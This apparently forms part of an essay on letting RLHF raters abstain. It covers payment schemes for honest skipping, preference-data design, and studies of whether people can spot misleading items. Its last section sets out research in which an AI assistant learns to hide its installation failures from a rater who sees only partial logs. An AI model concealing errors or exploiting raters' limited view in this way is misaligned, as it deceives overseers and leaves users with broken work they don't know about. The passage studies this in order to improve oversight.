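Raters who earn a fixed amount for each label have no reason to skip one. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment scheme that gives them a reason. The developer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and chooses a threshold T. Pay for the whole task starts at a set amount. Each correct answer to a hidden question multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped hidden question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer to one reduces it to the minimum, which may be zero.

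In one example, T is 1/2 and there are three hidden questions. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. If a worker thinks her answer has a probability p of being right, giving it multiplies her expected reward by p/T, so she gains by answering only if p is greater than T.

Raters who approve or reject would need a higher threshold, because the verdict they favor always has at least an even chance of being correct in their view. With T at 0.8, a correct verdict would raise the reward by 25%. A developer who wanted a stricter standard for approvals could raise the reward by only about 5% for a correct approval and by 25% for a correct rejection. Raters would then do best by approving when they were more than 95% confident that the output was correct, rejecting when they were less than 20% confident, and skipping otherwise, as in the last row of the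 first table. Some might skip more often than that, since they would be risking the whole reward for a 5% gain.

Adding up payments can also encourage honest skipping. A worker could earn a full share for each correct answer, T times that share for each skip and nothing for a mistake. But on questions with two options and the same 80-cent maximum, someone who guessed at random would earn 40 cents on average under this additive scheme, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying one.

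Shah and Zhou prove that their scheme is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the hidden questions are all wrong. They also prove that no scheme that rewards honest skipping can pay the minimum to everyone without a correct answer, because a worker who knew nothing would then lose nothing by guessing. A developer who wants honest abstentions must therefore pay more than the minimum to a rater who skips everything.

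They tried the scheme on nine tasks, ranging from image annotation to speech recognition, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, 35 workers took part in each of three conditions. One group answered every question for a fixed payment per correct answer. Another could skip questions under the multiplying scheme, and the last group could also rate their confidence. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at similar or lower total cost.

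People could have made fewer errors on the questions they attempted simply because they skipped the hard ones. Shah and Zhou therefore combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks and scored every question. The skipping scheme still had a lower error rate in most cases, and in many its error rate was half the ordinary rate or less.

Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary because the workers encountered the scheme only briefly and for small sums. The skip option and the payment also changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The more serious limit for RLHF is the assumption that workers roughly know how likely they are to be right. In one set of simulations, Shah and Zhou relaxed this assumption by adding random error to workers' confidence, and skipping still helped. But random error makes people too sure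 about as often as it makes them too doubtful, while training a model on raters' approval pushes it towards outputs that make raters too sure.

The hidden questions could offset part of this if they came from the current policy and included errors that had fooled earlier raters. A rater who lost her whole reward for approving a persuasive wrong answer would at least learn that such answers exist. If the questions came from an older model, she might learn to watch for errors that the policy no longer makes.

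### "Can't tell" in preference data

An option to abstain has existed in RLHF almost from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues let evaluators mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They recorded ties as an even split and left incomparable pairs out of the data. This kept ties separate from uncertainty, whereas Meta's lowest rating for Llama 2 combined them. The option to abstain could not have exposed OpenAI's simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because evaluators thought they saw it grasp the object.

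Most later datasets don't keep the distinction. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let annotators choose neither answer, because that choice seems to provide no useful information about either. NVIDIA's annotators could indicate that neither response was valid, but this records a judgment of the responses, not doubt about that judgment.

Wen and colleagues gave raters an "unsure" option, but false approvals still rose. The pay gave raters little reason to choose that option, so the result doesn't show what would happen if raters were paid to abstain. Researchers could test this the same way as confidence weights, by comparing policies trained on labels collected with and without paid abstention.

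### Can raters tell which outputs to skip?

The main objection to letting raters abstain is that they will do so only when they feel unsure. Chow's rule, which abstains when confidence is too low, is optimal only if the probabilities behind that confidence are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls that impossible in practice. Small errors may not matter much, but RLHF can make raters' confidence very inaccurate by changing how convincing the model's mistakes are.

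In the Gaussian example, half of all outputs are wrong. Suppose the rater approves an output when it is at least 80% likely to be correct, rejects it when it is at most 20% likely, and otherwise skips it. The table shows what happens after training if she adjusts to the model's new errors and if she instead trusts her impressions as much as before.

| | Before training | After, if she adjusts | After, if she doesn't |
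|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved | 62% | 19% | 62% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 5% | 3% | 24% |
| Outputs skipped | 33% | 78% | 42% |

If the rater doesn't adjust for the change in errors, she skips somewhat more than before, because more of the wrong outputs now give her middling impressions. But she should be skipping 78%, and her false approval rate is eight times what it would be if she knew about the change.

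A developer with gold labels for a sample of outputs could make part of the adjustment for the rater. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when a classifier's probability estimates contain errors, a single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For raters, that could mean a stricter cut-off for approvals. This is easier if raters report their confidence on every output, because the developer can move the cut-off later. A skip button shows only which outputs fell below the rater's own cut-off. Both methods require raters to be less confident about wrong outputs than about correct ones.

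Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, tested whether people who are warned about deceptive items can pick them out. In the first experiment, 20 students compared the lengths of irregular lines and the areas of shapes. They were told that most people had chosen the wrong answer for some pairs, and they said which pairs they thought were deceptive. In the second, participants were told that exactly half the pairs were deceptive. In the third, 50 students did the same with geography questions.

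| Experiment | Misleading items flagged as deceptive | Ordinary items flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and shapes, warned about some items | 53% | 51% |
| Lines and shapes, told that half were misleading | 51% | 49% |
| Geography questions, warned about some items | 46% | 47% |
| Geography questions, shown the correct answer | 61% | 42% |
| Trick problems and ordinary problems | 45% | 20% |

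None of the first three differences was statistically significant. The samples were small, but the results still make a strong ability unlikely. For the geography questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in the wrong direction to 3.5 points in the right one. If the students in the second experiment had abstained on every pair they flagged, they would have discarded half their answers, and 49% of the remaining pairs would still have been misleading.

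The warning did little to improve the students' own answers either. In the second experiment, they were right on 72% of ordinary pairs and 29% of misleading ones. They were about two percentage points less confident on misleading pairs, which Koriat suggests could reflect a faint sense of conflict. There was no such difference on the geography questions.

People did better when they could see the correct answer, as the fourth row shows. Koriat suspects they then asked themselves whether they would have got it wrong. This doesn't help a rater who lacks the correct answer, but it suggests that experts who have it could pick out the outputs most likely to fool others and use them as hidden test questions.

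The last row comes from 22 people who had up to 20 seconds to look at each problem. One trick problem is how long a frog takes to get out of a thirty-metre well if it climbs two metres each day and slips back one each night. Most people give a quick wrong answer to problems like this. Koriat argues that people can sense something suspicious when the tempting answer comes from a different kind of thinking than the right one, though he calls the comparison only suggestive. When the same process leads to both right and wrong answers, the wrong answers feel no different from the right ones.

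Abstention should help most with errors that a rater would catch if she stopped to think. She might notice, for example, that a program handles the obvious case but fails on an empty list. She probably still wouldn't catch an invented statistic in an otherwise sound argument, because she believes it for the same reasons she believes real ones.

*Removable Defects* (2026) applies Chow's rule to AI systems that must either act or pass a task on. It cites a proof that when a decision-maker can use only a limited range of rules, a threshold on its own confidence is not the best way to decide when to abstain. It concludes that a separate detector should make that decision. For RLHF, a developer could train a model on rechecked labels to predict which approvals are wrong, then send the approvals it flags to an expert, whether or not the rater had doubts.

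### Raters who cannot see everything

Sometimes the rater can't see the evidence of an error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log of its commands. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the failure.

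The modelled rater knows that her view is incomplete. She gives each possible course of events a probability based on the log, and judges the log by the average value of those possibilities:

apparent value of a log = sum over possible events of (her probability for the events × their true value)

Suppose that skipping the program is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −10 because the user won't know to fix it. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, the log is worth −2 to her. That is better than the −5 for an error message, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. This remains true as long as she puts that chance below 50%. Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in theory and confirmed it in small simulations with an artificial rater.

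A rater with a 2% suspicion would confidently approve the silent log rather than abstain. A rater with a 30% suspicion might well abstain, but the effect again depends on how the developer treats abstentions. If the developer drops them, silent logs get few labels, and their score depends on how the reward model generalises from other logs. If the developer counts them as rejections, the assistant loses reward for silent logs even when nothing went wrong.

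Lang and colleagues show that too much suspicion can also do harm. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who distrusts silence can lead the assistant to print long logs that she would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues also prove that, when each course of events always produces the same log, a policy that seems best to the rater but isn't must do at least one of two things. It either makes the rater overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, or gives up real value to keep her from underestimating them.

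How suspicious a rater should be depends on how often the assistant hides failures, which training changes. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her judgments would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. A developer who knew her beliefs could correct for them. This kind of correction produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while ordinary RLHF produced it in none. In the fourth case, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to determine what she valued.

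Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap judgments based on partial views with expensive ones based on full views. Abstentions could help decide which outputs get a full view, but a developer should choose some of them at random, because only random checks could reveal a hidden failure in a log that no rater doubted.
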